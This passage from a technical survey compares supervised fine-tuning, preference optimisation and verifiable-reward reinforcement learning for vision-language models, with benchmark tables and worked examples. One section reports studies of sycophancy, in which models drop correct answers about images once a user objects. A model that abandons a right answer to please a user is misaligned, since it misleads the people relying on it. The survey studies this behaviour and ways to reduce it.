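They tested the resulting models on MM-AlignBench, their own set of 252 open-ended questions, where GPT-4o compares each answer with one by an earlier Claude model. Without any preference training, the win rate rose from 20.6% to 57.1% with the 7B language model and from 26.6% to 62.3% with a 32B one. Scores on general visual questions mostly improved too.

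Zhao and colleagues used the OmniAlign-V answers as the chosen answers for DPO. To get the rejected ones, they had an ordinary LLaVA-NeXT model write several answers to each question, and a language model picked the one that strayed furthest from the question. The table gives win rates before and after DPO.

| Starting model | MM-AlignBench, before | MM-AlignBench, after | WildVision, before | WildVision, after |
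|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B, usual SFT data | 9.5 | 11.1 | 30.4 | 35.5 |
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B, with OmniAlign-V | 57.1 | 64.3 | 29.6 | 41.8 |
| InternVL2-8B | 31.4 | 64.7 | 48.6 | 51.4 |

The first two rows show why good demonstrations should come first. DPO on the OmniAlign-V answers left the ordinary model at 11.1% on MM-AlignBench, while SFT that included the same answers reached 57.1%. These long, structured answers were probably too different from the ordinary model's own for DPO to teach it to write them.

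InternVL2-8B gained 33 points from DPO without SFT on OmniAlign-V. Zhao and colleagues suggest that its proprietary training data already included similar open-ended answers, so DPO only had to make them more common. This fits the text-only study *Insights into Alignment*, in which Saeidi, Verma and colleagues (2024) found that DPO performed poorly in dialogue without SFT. After SFT, DPO and three related methods did best with only 1,000 to 10,000 training examples.

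How much DPO adds after SFT depends on the benchmark. For the model trained on OmniAlign-V, DPO added 7 points on MM-AlignBench, far less than SFT had, and 12 points on WildVision. SFT's contribution on WildVision is uncertain because Zhao and colleagues give two scores for what appears to be the same ordinary 7B model. The new SFT data added 6 points if that model scored 23.4, but nothing if it scored 30.4, as in the table above. At 32B, however, SFT on the new data raised the WildVision score by 15 points.

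WildVision is probably a fairer test than MM-AlignBench. MM-AlignBench and the OmniAlign-V training data both use questions from GPT-4o and similarly chosen images, so a model trained on OmniAlign-V had already been trained on very similar material. The judge, GPT-4o, also wrote most of the training answers and may give higher scores to answers in its own style.

The DPO gains after SFT are still evidence that rejected answers can help, because the model had already trained on the chosen ones. Part of the gain may have come from extra training, but Zhao and colleagues did not report a further round of SFT on the chosen answers, which would have tested this. Amirloo and colleagues saw what they call a distillation-like benefit when chosen answers came from strong models, and SFT can also provide much of that benefit.

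### Whether the judges rewarded length

Model judges tend to favour longer answers, so a higher win rate may partly reflect length. In the opening example of *OmniAlign-V*, the preferred answer has 268 words and the other has 85. Longer answers are sometimes intended, as in *M2-omni* (2025), which lists brevity among the faults its preference stage was meant to correct. But a longer answer is not an improvement for a user who wants a short one.

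A simple correction is to fit the judge's decisions to

$$P(\text{win})=\sigma(a+b\,d),$$

where $d$ is how much longer the model's answer is than its rival's, in hundreds of words. The value $b$ measures the judge's taste for length, and $\sigma(a)$ estimates the win rate between answers of equal length. If $b$ were 0.5 and one model wrote 183 more words per answer, as in the opening example, it would win 71% of comparisons even with $a=0$, which means no advantage at equal length. This correction is imperfect, because longer answers may also contain more useful information.

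Zhao and colleagues do not report length-corrected results for MM-AlignBench or WildVision. For their text-only test, they cite the length-controlled version of AlpacaEval. On that test, SFT with the OmniAlign-V examples raised the 7B model's win rate against GPT-4 from 3.8% to 7.8% and the 32B model's from 7.0% to 18.0%. If these figures are length-controlled, some of the benefit of SFT remains after the correction. There is no similar test of DPO.

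Results for separate parts of the dataset are mixed. Adding about 110,000 detailed answers to knowledge and reasoning questions only raised the 7B model's win rate on MM-AlignBench from 20.6% to 23.4%. Adding examples with explicit instructions then raised it to 36.5%. If the judge rewarded only length, the detailed answers would probably have raised the win rate more. But when the starting dataset was a tenth of the size, 33,000 similar answers raised the win rate from 15.1% to 35.3%.

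DPO can make the problem worse if the chosen answers are usually longer. A rejected answer of 85 words ends early, so the model can widen the margin by becoming less likely to stop there. The risk is lower with the MM-IFEngine pairs because many chosen answers had to respect a word limit that was missing from the prompts for the rejected answers. IFEval also penalises extra words when an instruction limits length.

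None of these studies had people compare answers from before and after DPO for style or helpfulness, though such ratings would help. Ding and colleagues checked whether people agreed with the benchmark's verdicts. In *OmniAlign-V*, two of the researchers reviewed the benchmark questions and checked chart answers for the training data. The human evaluations of RLHF-V and RLAIF-V mainly concerned false statements.

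*M3PO* (Gao, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) reports a "human preference" score, but the judgments came from GPT-4V rather than people. The method samples 32 answers from the model being trained and uses the one that an outside model rates highest as the preferred answer. The rejected answer is one that the outside model rates much lower but that the model being trained is still likely to produce, so in principle the training targets confident mistakes.

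In the M3PO experiments, LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 68.3 on an instruction-following test before training, 70.2 after SFT, 71.0 after ordinary DPO and 71.8 with M3PO. The SFT and DPO runs used different data, so the small difference between their scores is weak evidence of which method is better. GPT-4V could also help rate the training answers, which makes its later judgement of the trained model less independent.

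A developer should therefore report answer length with every win rate and have people compare a sample of answers of similar length. If DPO's lead disappears in that comparison, a prompt asking for more detail may have the same effect.

### Holding to a right answer when the user objects

Sycophancy here means abandoning a correct answer because the user disagrees. For example, a sycophantic model might correctly say that a photo shows three chairs, then change its answer to four when the user says there are four. The main study of sycophancy in VLMs compares the probabilities a model gives to a right and a wrong option, so length plays no part in it.

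Li, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *Have the Vision-Language Models Lost Confidence?*, tested whether models keep a right answer when the user objects, using 1,500 simple questions and objections in three tones. LLaVA-1.5-7B gave up 94.6% of its right answers. GPT-4V gave up about 31% when the user was gentle and 57% when the user was forceful. In both model families tested at two sizes, the larger model was more sycophantic overall. Repeating the objection up to five times raised the sycophancy rate by less than 5 percentage points.

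Li, Ji and colleagues tried three remedies on LLaVA-1.5. First, they prompted the model to be confident and stand up for what is right. For SFT, they mixed 1,000 new examples into the model's original 665,000. Some of the new examples showed the model keeping a right answer, and others showed it accepting a valid correction. For DPO, they used 10,000 examples of the same two kinds. The table shows how often the model gave up a right answer and how often it accepted a correction when its first answer was wrong.

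| Remedy | Gave up a right answer | Accepted a right correction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.6% | 98.6% |
| Prompt | 87% | 88% |
| SFT | 25% | 42% |
| DPO | 5% | 2% |

DPO almost eliminated sycophancy, but the model then ignored nearly every valid correction. SFT was the only remedy that left the model accepting correct suggestions much more often than wrong ones. The comparison is uneven, however, because DPO used ten times as many new examples and SFT mixed its examples into a very large dataset. More SFT examples might have reduced sycophancy further, or made the model ignore valid corrections as often as it did after DPO.

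Which model is better depends on when users object. Suppose the first answer is right 84.7% of the time, as it was for the original LLaVA-1.5. Let users dispute a share $a$ of right answers and correct a share $b$ of wrong ones. The change in accuracy after the user's reply is

$$0.153\,b\,C-0.847\,a\,S,$$

where $C$ is the rate of accepting right corrections and $S$ is the rate of giving up right answers. Using the figures in the table, SFT gives a better final result than DPO when $b$ is more than about 2.8 times $a$. When $b$ is more than about 6.8 times $a$, the original model does best of all. Users who mostly speak up when they can see a mistake are therefore poorly served by the DPO model, while a model exposed to careless or misleading objections benefits from its firmness.

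Li, Ji and colleagues link sycophancy to weak attention to the image in the model's later layers. Their remedies increased that attention, and amplifying it directly, without training, also reduced sycophancy. But more attention to the image can't fully explain the DPO result. A model that attended more to the image should accept valid corrections more often, because the image supports them. The DPO model seems mainly to have learned to keep its first answer.

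General preference data may make sycophancy worse, since earlier work cited by Li, Ji and colleagues found that people comparing answers often prefer the one that agrees with them. A developer who wants to correct this needs preference pairs in which the right response depends on the image. For example, two pairs could use the same dialogue, in which the model says "three chairs" and the user replies "there are four", but one photo would show three chairs and the other four. The chosen answer would stay at "three" for the first photo and change to "four" for the second, so a model that always kept its answer or always agreed with the user would get one of them wrong.

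## Tasks with one checkable answer

Some VLM products only have to get one thing right about each image or video, such as the total on an invoice, the type of defect on a part, or the answer to a fixed question. SFT is often enough for these tasks, and human preferences add little because the developer already knows the right answer. Where SFT falls short, the alternative to try is reinforcement learning in which a program checks the answer. Models trained this way have handled changed rules and images better than SFT models, but improving the SFT data and settings can remove much of the difference.

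### Supervised tuning on traffic videos

In July 2026, NVIDIA described how it adapted Cosmos 3 Nano, its 16-billion-parameter model for video and robotics, to answer multiple-choice questions about traffic videos, each with four options. One question is whether a road is straight, curved, or an intersection with or without a signal. The Toyota dataset has more than 8,000 training and validation examples.

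NVIDIA used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of SFT that leaves each original weight matrix $W$ unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices, $BA$. Training adjusts only $B$ and $A$. If $W$ has 4,096 rows and columns and the thin matrices have rank 16, they contain about 131,000 numbers in total, less than 1% of the 16.8 million in $W$. NVIDIA estimates that LoRA takes about a seventh of the GPU hours that full SFT would need.

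Accuracy rose from 54.41% to 87.14% in one run, which took about 30 minutes on eight A100 GPUs. A search over settings such as learning rate and rank then raised it to 93.35%, roughly halving the remaining errors. Because the settings were chosen to maximise validation accuracy, 93.35% may be somewhat optimistic for new videos.

NVIDIA reported these figures itself and did not compare SFT with preference training or reinforcement learning. The figures show that SFT was sufficient for one task, but another method might have done as well or better.

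Still, there is good reason to expect little from preference pairs when the answer is a single letter, because each pair acts on the scores of only two options, while SFT acts on all of them. Suppose the model's scores for A, B, C and D give probabilities of 0.5, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, and D is right. The SFT gradient pushes D's score up by 0.7 and the scores of A, B and C down by 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1. A DPO pair with D preferred to A acts only on the scores of D and A.

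When the model writes out its reasoning first, the answer becomes a small part of what SFT trains it to imitate. In a 200-token solution that ends in a one-token answer, the answer supplies one of the 200 terms in the loss. *SOLE-R1* (2026), which trains a model to estimate a robot's progress from video, gives this as a reason its estimates were less accurate with SFT alone. Adding a stage that rewarded accurate estimates made the model more useful for training robots, but that model also trained for longer.

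### How a program's check becomes a training signal

*HopChain* (2026) defines the simplest reward in verifiable-reward training for VLMs as 1 if the model's answer matches the known one and 0 otherwise.

GRPO, which Song and colleagues used in their check on a box-drawing task, turns these rewards into updates by comparing several answers to the same question. Suppose an invoice total is 1,482.50 and the model reads it four times:

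| Sampled answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 1,482.50 | 1 | +1.73 |
| 1,432.50 | 0 | −0.58 |
| 1,482.00 | 0 | −0.58 |
| 148.25 | 0 | −0.58 |

The advantage shows how much better an answer did than the rest of its group:

$$A_k=\frac{r_k-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}.$$

When one of four answers is right, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so the right answer gets a normalized reward of $0.75/0.433=1.73$ and each wrong one gets $-0.25/0.433=-0.58$. If three of the four were right, each right answer would get +0.58 and the wrong one −1.73.

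Training then raises the probability of every token in answers with a positive advantage and lowers it in the others. To keep the steps small, GRPO tracks the ratio $\rho$ between a token's current probability and its probability when the model wrote the answer, and maximises the average of

$$\min\big(\rho A_k,\ \text{clip}(\rho,1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\,A_k\big).$$

With $\epsilon=0.2$, a token in the right answer stops contributing to the gradient once its probability has risen by 20%. The model then samples new answers and the process repeats, usually with a penalty for moving away from the reference model.

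If all four answers to a question are right or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. A model that never reads an invoice correctly therefore can't learn to do so this way. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that this problem is most severe in unfamiliar subjects.

### When the rules or the images change

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai et al., 2025) tested whether skills taught by SFT and RL carry over when the task changes. The researchers gave Llama-3.2-Vision-11B some initial SFT, then used equal amounts of computation to train it further with either SFT or PPO. The PPO training used a program to check the answers.

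In the card game, the model sees four playing cards and must write an equation that combines their values to make 24. During training, the jack, queen and king each counted as 10. In the rule test, they counted as 11, 12 and 13. A separate visual test used red suits instead of black ones.

In the navigation task, the model follows directions through street photos. Chu and colleagues trained it with compass directions, which the rule test replaced with "left" and "right". For the visual test, they trained it on routes in New York and tested it on 18 routes in nine cities. The table gives percentages for the versions with images.

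| Change | Before | More SFT | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, new values | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Cards, red suits | 23.6 | 13.7 | 41.2 |
| Navigation, new direction words | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |
| Navigation, other cities | 16.7 | 11.1 | 77.8 |

More SFT made the model worse on all four tests, and reinforcement learning made it better. The text-only versions of the two rule tests showed the same pattern. The figures for new direction words are the share of individual steps that were right, and neither method completed more than 1% of whole routes. In the other cities, the model completed 3 of 18 routes at the start, 2 after more SFT and 14 after reinforcement learning, so the gain from reinforcement learning is large but the loss from SFT is a single route.

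Two features of the setup also helped reinforcement learning. The reward penalised misreading the cards, which may partly explain why the model became better at recognising them. The model could also retry after the program rejected an answer. In the text-only card game, reinforcement learning improved performance under the new rule by 5.99 points with ten attempts, but by only 0.48 with one. A form reader that gets one attempt may therefore gain much less.

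Chu and colleagues found that SFT was still needed before reinforcement learning. When they skipped it in the text-only card game, every reinforcement learning run failed, because the model wrote long, unstructured replies from which the program couldn't extract an answer. Too much SFT was also a problem. SFT had fitted one navigation model so closely to compass directions that it got fewer than 1% of steps right with the new ones, and reinforcement learning could not fix this.

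### Removing the hardest examples from SFT

In a later study, *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?*, Lu, Feng and colleagues (2026) confirmed that VLMs trained with reinforcement learning handle changed images better than those trained with ordinary SFT. Their results suggest that much of the difference comes from the choice of training examples. They noted that GRPO learns only from questions that the model sometimes gets right. SFT also trains on questions that the model always gets wrong, and these produced the largest gradients.

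They had Qwen2.5-VL models answer each training question eight times and sorted the questions into easy (all eight answers correct), medium (some correct) and hard (none correct). They then compared GRPO on all the data with SFT on different subsets. The tasks were naming objects and drawing boxes around them. In the table, "changed" is the average over four tests with unfamiliar images or descriptions.

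| Training | 3B, ImageNet | 3B, changed | 7B, ImageNet | 7B, changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, all examples | 91.9 | 56.5 | 93.7 | 57.6 |
| GRPO, all examples | 89.3 | 58.3 | 90.8 | 59.5 |
| SFT, medium only | 90.2 | 59.0 | 92.2 | 60.4 |
| SFT, easy and medium | 89.4 | 59.4 | 91.4 | 61.1 |

(The paper prints 62.1 for the last figure, but the four scores behind it average 61.1.)

SFT without the hard examples beat GRPO on the changed tests at both sizes. GRPO also took 4.9 times as long for naming objects and 3.2 times as long for drawing boxes, even when SFT's time included sorting the examples. But on familiar ImageNet photos, ordinary SFT, which keeps the hard examples, was best by 1.5 to 3 points. A factory camera that always photographs the same parts under the same lights is closer to the ImageNet case, so the developer should keep the hard examples unless their labels are wrong.

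LoRA may also have limited the harm from SFT in these tests. When Lu and colleagues trained all the parameters of the 7B model, ordinary SFT scored 28.4 on artistic renderings of the objects, versus 49.6 with LoRA. GRPO and SFT on medium examples both scored about 47. With the 3B model, GRPO beat the filtered SFT by more than 5 points on this test, so filtering does not fully replace GRPO.

The amount of data matters too. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* that reinforcement learning usually trains on several sampled solutions per question, while SFT trains on one. When they trained a text-only model with SFT on as many solutions as reinforcement learning had used, about 138,000, the two methods generalised about equally well from mathematics to other subjects. But 90% of the best SFT mixture came from a model already trained with reinforcement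 learning, so a developer using this approach would still need to run reinforcement learning.

### Whether reinforcement learning forgets less

A developer may also want the form reader to keep its other abilities. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3B language model on mathematics, chemistry or tool use, and a 7B robot-control model on picking up a can. They tried many settings for SFT and GRPO and compared the best trade-offs each method achieved between new and old skills. When the two methods scored the same on the new task, GRPO preserved more of the old skills.

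Forgetting increased with the KL divergence between the trained and starting models, measured on the new task. KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small digit-recognition experiment and 71% in the language models.

An example shows why GRPO tends to cause less drift than SFT. Suppose the starting model gives three right answers probabilities of 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, and wrong answers 0.5 in total. GRPO rewards any right answer, so it can make the model fully accurate by doubling the three probabilities to 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. The KL divergence from the starting model, in the direction used for the RLHF penalty, is then $\log 2=0.69$. If every demonstration gives the second answer, SFT also moves the model towards full accuracy, but it does so by pushing that answer's probability towards 1, and the divergence approaches $\log 10=2.30$.

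GRPO forgot less than SFT because it trained on the model's own answers, rather than because it penalised wrong ones. In the chemistry task, Shenfeld and colleagues tested a method that sampled answers from the model and trained only on the right ones, and it behaved much like GRPO. SimPO, which learned from fixed pairs of right and wrong answers, forgot about as much as SFT. Preference training on other models' answers may therefore not protect old skills. DPO's reference model might help, but the study did not test it.

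How much more a VLM forgets with SFT than with reinforcement learning depends on how much the task changes. In *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting in Visual Continual Learning with Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, Lou, Guo and colleagues (2026) taught Qwen2-VL-2B 200 image categories in ten batches, without returning to earlier ones. Accuracy on earlier batches fell from its peak by an average of 39.8 points with SFT and 20.0 with GRPO. When the categories stayed the same and only the image style changed, it fell by 1.3 points with SFT and 0.3 with GRPO. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *Taming the Implicit* that forgetting also rises sharply under several reinforcement learning methods when tasks differ greatly.

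Keeping the old data can matter more than the choice of algorithm. In the study by Lou and colleagues, SFT on all 200 categories at once reached 89.6% accuracy, while GRPO in ten batches ended at 74.7%. A developer who adds a new defect type should usually retrain on the old types as well. On another dataset, TinyImageNet, however, SFT reached only 34.7% even with all the data, compared with 71.5% for GRPO.

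SFT's settings may account for some of the forgetting. Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, fine-tuned a 7B language model on tool use and found that a lower learning rate and smaller batches preserved 9.3 points more of its old performance but lowered its score on the new task by 1 point. In another test, SFT matched GRPO's score on the new task with almost no forgetting. But on legal exam questions, SFT still caused more forgetting than a method that trained on the model's own answers.

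These experiments used only text, but the lesson probably applies to VLMs, including the one that became worse at reading text after SFT in Ding and colleagues' study. Before switching training methods to prevent forgetting, a developer should try a lower learning rate and test the model's old skills along with the new one.

### What a checker misses

If one of two readings of an invoice total is right, a program can identify it using almost no compute. If both are wrong, a preference for one of them doesn't give the model the right total, and an annotator may favour the more confident explanation. So when a program can check the answer, the alternative to SFT is a verifiable reward, not human preferences. For DPO, the program can build the pairs by matching a right sampled answer with a wrong one.

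*VBVR-Pro* (2026) offers a rare comparison of training methods on visual reasoning tasks, using the same starting model and data. The overall score was 0.503 with SFT, 0.508 with a reward that apparently came from a VLM judge, and 0.548 with a verifiable reward. The models seem to have answered by generating visuals rather than text, so the result may not apply to a model that reads forms.

A checker can still mark a right answer wrong. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes a test in which this happened to five of six right answers that used the Greek style for thousands. In the invoice example, a correct reading of "1.482,50" could get a reward of 0, and training would then make that reading less likely. The checker should therefore convert numbers, dates and units to one format before comparing them.

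Checking only the answer also leaves the explanation unchecked. On a four-way question, a model that guesses eight times has a $1-0.75^8$, or 90%, chance of being right at least once. GRPO then makes the whole lucky reply more likely, including any false reasoning in it. The explanation can also switch languages. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* cites a case in which a small model rewarded only for accuracy stopped using the requested language. Adding an automatic reward for consistent language fixed this without lowering accuracy.

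A program can't easily judge whether an explanation is clear or tactful, so developers usually train such replies with a learned reward model, as Yin, Fu and colleagues note in *Where and What to Reward?* (2026). If a factory operator has to act on the explanation of a defect, preference pairs could improve that explanation once the classifier is accurate. Both answers in each pair should name the right defect, so that the preference concerns only the explanation. If nobody reads the explanation, there is no reason to pay for preference pairs.

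## What released models do after supervised fine-tuning

Some developers release a VLM straight after SFT, while others add preference training, reinforcement learning or both. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) stopped at SFT with its Molmo models, and people in its own evaluation ranked the largest almost level with GPT-4o. The InternVL developers added a preference stage, mainly to improve reasoning, and published a rare comparison of preference training and SFT on the same answers. SFT alone achieved about three-quarters of the improvement from preference training on one reasoning benchmark and about half on another.

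### Molmo's two supervised stages

*Molmo and PixMo* (Deitke, Clark and colleagues, 2024) describes how Ai2 trained its Molmo models. The models first learned to write detailed captions for 712,000 images. SFT then taught them to answer questions, read documents and clocks, and point at objects. Ai2 wrote in its announcement, *Molmo* (2024), "We do not use RLHF."

Annotators' judgements still shaped the SFT data. For 162,000 question-and-answer pairs, an annotator wrote a question about an image, and a language model drafted an answer from a caption and any text found in the image. The annotator either accepted the draft or explained what was wrong and asked for a revision. Ai2 could have paired each rejected draft with its accepted revision as preference data, much like the corrections in RLHF-V, but it used the accepted answers as demonstrations.

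Ai2 also controlled style without preference pairs. Deitke and colleagues kept academic datasets with very short answers in the training data, but put a label naming the dataset before each question. The model learned to answer in that style only when it saw the label, which ordinary users never type.

A length hint in the prompt controlled how long the captions were. The hint was a number, roughly the target length in characters divided by 15, so 40 meant about 600 characters. The average caption came within 10 characters of the expected length. Short captions left more out but could be more accurate, so a developer could adjust the hint to balance completeness against accuracy without retraining.

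### How people ranked Molmo

For the human evaluation, about 870 people compared answers from 27 models, giving more than 325,000 ratings. Deitke and colleagues turned the ratings into Elo scores with the Bradley-Terry model. On the usual Elo scale, a lead of $d$ points corresponds to an expected win rate of

$$P(\text{win})=\frac{1}{1+10^{-d/400}},$$

with a tie counted as half a win. Molmo-72B scored 1077 and GPT-4o 1079, which is practically a tie. Qwen2-VL-72B, built on a language model from the same family and size, scored 1037, so Molmo's expected win rate against it was about 56%.

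Molmo-72B did less well in an independent ranking, Chatbot Arena, where members of the public compare models. It scored 98 points below the same version of GPT-4o, an expected win rate of about 36%, and was level with Qwen2-VL-72B. Deitke and colleagues suggest that the two evaluations used different kinds of question, since theirs included many on counting and description, which Molmo does well. The workers who wrote their evaluation questions had also done other annotation tasks for Ai2, which may have made the questions resemble the training data.

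A smaller evaluation shows how much the supervised data mattered. The last column gives each 7B model's win rate, excluding ties, against the model trained on the full mixture.

| Training data | Benchmark average | Elo | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full mixture | 76.9 | 1014 | |
| Without the annotators' questions and answers | 76.8 | 995 | 40% |
| Without the detailed captions | 74.9 | 990 | 35% |
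| Academic datasets only | 72.5 | 897 | 17% |

Removing the annotators' questions and answers barely changed the benchmark average, but people clearly liked the resulting model less. A developer who chose SFT data by benchmark scores alone might have discarded those examples. As with OmniAlign-V, better demonstrations made open-ended answers more appealing. Ai2 did not test whether preference training would have improved the answers further.

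### Molmo2 against newer models

*Molmo2* (Clark, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) again used no preference stage. Its models have 4 to 8 billion parameters and accept video as well as images. Training began with captioning and pointing, continued with SFT on about 9 million examples, and ended with a short round of SFT on longer inputs. That last round raised the 4B model's average on questions about long videos from 64.4 to 67.4, but lowered its captioning score from 42.3 to 39.9.

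They also changed the SFT loss to stop long answers from dominating it. A video caption can exceed 4,000 tokens, while a multiple-choice answer has one. For most tasks, they gave each token in an answer of $n$ tokens a weight of $4/\sqrt{n}$, so the whole answer has a weight of $4\sqrt{n}$. An answer of 400 tokens then counts 20 times as much as a one-token answer, instead of 400 times. In a test with video data only, the weighting raised the question-answering average from 64.0 to 64.8 and lowered the captioning score from 40.0 to 39.5. The gain is small, but the weighting takes little work to try when SFT on long answers makes a model worse at short ones, as happened in Song and colleagues' comparison with DPO.

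For the human ranking, annotators made about 105,000 comparisons of answers about videos. The table shows the results alongside the average score on the video benchmarks and the scores on two image reasoning benchmarks, MathVista (mathematics) and MMMU (college subjects).

| Model | Elo | Video average | MathVista | MMMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1096 | 71.2 | 84.6 | 79.6 |
| Molmo2-8B | 1057 | 63.1 | 58.9 | 53.0 |
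| Qwen3-VL-8B | 1054 | 59.5 | 77.2 | 69.6 |
| GPT-5 | 1031 | 70.6 | 82.7 | 81.8 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 941 | 54.1 | 78.4 | 73.4 |

Human judges rated Molmo2-8B as highly as Qwen3-VL-8B and far higher than InternVL3.5-8B, whose developers used reinforcement learning to improve reasoning. But Molmo2-8B was 17 to 20 points behind both on the reasoning benchmarks. Clark and colleagues suggest that their training mixture lacked multimodal reasoning data. Reinforcement learning may also explain part of the gap, but these models differ in too many ways to tell.

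Human judges also don't always prefer the more accurate model. They rated GPT-5 below the smaller GPT-5 mini (1076), although GPT-5 scored 5.6 points higher on the video benchmarks. They may have preferred the smaller model's writing style. For this evaluation, Clark and colleagues sampled Molmo2's answers with some randomness and a penalty for repeated words, because this made long answers more natural. Developers who dislike a model's style should try such settings before retraining it.

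### How mixed preference optimisation works

After SFT, the Qwen2.5-VL developers used DPO, and the InternVL3 developers used mixed preference optimisation (MPO). *Enhancing the Reasoning Ability of Multimodal Large Language Models* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced MPO to improve answers in which the model reasons step by step. On MathVista, InternVL2-8B scored 58.3 when it answered directly but 56.8 when it wrote out its reasoning first.

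They blame SFT for this. In SFT, the model predicts each token from a correct answer so far, but in use it has to continue its own text, which may already contain a mistake. A long solution gives such mistakes more room to build up. DPO seemed a natural remedy, but on a large dataset it could produce repetitive answers without sensible reasoning. MPO therefore combines three losses:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MPO}}=w_p\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}+w_q\mathcal{L}_{\text{quality}}+w_g\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}.$$

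The SFT loss here is the average per token of the chosen answer. The quality loss judges each answer separately instead of comparing the two:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{quality}}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta\Delta(y_w)-\delta\big)-\log\sigma\big(\delta-\beta\Delta(y_l)\big).$$

The loss pushes an answer's implicit reward, $\beta\Delta(y)$, above $\delta$ if the answer was chosen and below $\delta$ if it was rejected, where $\delta$ is a moving average of earlier rewards.

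The moving average $\delta$ weakens the quality loss's protection against the chosen answer becoming less likely. In outcome A of the earlier DPO example, the chosen and rejected answers had implicit rewards of 0.2 and −0.5. In outcome B, both had become less likely, with rewards of −0.3 and −1.0. If $\delta$ stays at zero, the quality loss is 1.07 for A and 1.17 for B, so it favours A. But if most pairs follow the same course, $\delta$ will drift towards the average reward, which is −0.15 in A and −0.65 in B. Once it gets there, each chosen answer is 0.35 above $\delta$ and each rejected answer 0.35 below it, so the loss is 1.07 in both cases.

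The SFT loss still differs between the two outcomes, because it depends directly on the chosen answer's probability. The experiments fit this explanation. Wang and colleagues tested DPO and several variants on one reasoning dataset and found that the trained models did little or no better when they wrote out their reasoning than when they answered directly. Adding the SFT loss improved step-by-step answers with every variant.

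### How the InternVL developers made the pairs

The dataset, MMPR, contains about 3 million pairs and needed no human comparisons. About 2.5 million of the pairs come from questions with known answers. InternVL2 models wrote several solutions to each question, and a program paired one that reached the right answer with one that did not. Solutions without a clear final answer also counted as wrong.

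The other 750,000 pairs came from questions without a clear right answer. Wang and colleagues used the model's full answer as the chosen one. To make the rejected answer, they cut that text in half and had the model finish it without seeing the image. For example, if the question was where a woman in a photo is, the first half might describe grass and benches, and the model would have to guess the rest.

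Wang and colleagues' method of producing rejected answers worked about as well as RLAIF-V's, which checks every claim separately. They kept RLAIF-V's prompts and chosen answers and replaced only the rejected answers. The share of InternVL2-8B's responses with a false object fell from 18.4% to 7.6%, compared with 7.3% when using RLAIF-V's own rejected answers. Their method used 571 tokens per pair, while RLAIF-V's used 993.

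### What MPO added to SFT on the same answers

The table gives scores before and after MPO. M3CoT covers reasoning in several subjects, LogicVista tests logic, and MM-Vet tests general questions.

| Benchmark | 8B, before | 8B, after | 76B, before | 76B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M3CoT | 59.3 | 79.2 | 65.4 | 82.0 |
| MathVista | 58.3 | 67.0 | 67.5 | 70.9 |
| MMMU | 51.2 | 54.0 | 58.3 | 64.4 |
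| LogicVista | 33.6 | 39.8 | 45.6 | 49.0 |
| MM-Vet | 54.2 | 56.2 | 65.7 | 69.5 |

The average gain over the seven reasoning benchmarks in Wang and colleagues' study was nearly the same at both model sizes, 8.2 points at 76B and 8.0 at 8B, although they write that the larger model improved more. Both models gained most on M3CoT, which also supplied some of the training questions, so the gains on the other benchmarks are a better guide to what a developer could expect on new tasks.

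Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned the 8B model on the chosen answers alone. The next table gives each model's scores when it wrote out its reasoning.

| Training | M3CoT | MathVista | MM-Vet | POPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 57.0 | 56.8 | 54.7 | 82.9 |
| SFT on chosen answers | 67.8 | 64.2 | 53.8 | 84.0 |
| MPO | 79.2 | 67.0 | 56.2 | 88.1 |

MPO was better than SFT on all four benchmarks, so the rejected answers probably helped. But SFT accounted for 7.4 of the 10.2 points gained on MathVista. The chosen answers came from InternVL2 models, so even SFT trained the 8B model on text much like its own. This may have reduced the mismatch between training and use that Wang and colleagues blame on SFT. A developer who can check answers automatically should therefore start by fine-tuning on the model's own correct solutions.

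MPO had mixed effects on questions without images. The average over 13 text benchmarks was 62.1 for the starting model, 62.0 after SFT and 63.0 after MPO. On IFEval, which tests whether models follow explicit instructions, MPO raised the score from 52.3 to 56.4, perhaps because solutions that ignored the required answer format had counted as wrong. On MMLU, a set of exam questions, the score fell from 73.2 to 71.8 after SFT and 71.0 after MPO, so the SFT term evidently didn't preserve every existing skill.

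### From preference pairs to mixed rewards

The MMPR pipeline treated tasks differently depending on whether a program could check the answers. Wang and colleagues used automatic checks for mathematics, science, charts and reading text in images. They did not use these checks for general visual questions and documents, because simple rules often reject good answers there, such as "couch" when the reference answer is "sofa".

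Later models, including Seed1.5-VL and Qwen3-VL, went through reinforcement learning that combined two kinds of reward. A program scored answers such as numbers or box positions, and a reward model or VLM judge scored open-ended replies.

InternVL moved in a similar direction. *InternVL3.5* (2025) describes "Cascade RL", which aims to improve reasoning through offline reinforcement learning followed by online training on newly generated answers. Starting offline makes sense because that stage takes less compute and can make correct answers common enough for the online stage to reward.

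Reasoning does not help with every visual task. *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025) reports that the model scored 91.7 with its reasoning mode and 91.9 without it when judging which of two points in a photo was closer. When estimating distances, its relative error was higher with reasoning (0.136) than without (0.116). These results suggest that longer reasoning would make a product that measures depth use more compute for each answer without making it more accurate.

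### What closed developers disclose

Developers of closed models say more about how their products should behave than about which training stage produced that behaviour. In its 2023 system card for GPT-4V, OpenAI reported that it had used RLHF and taught the model to refuse most requests to identify people from photos. OpenAI did not publish a comparison with a version trained by SFT alone, so the card gives no evidence that RLHF was necessary for these refusals.

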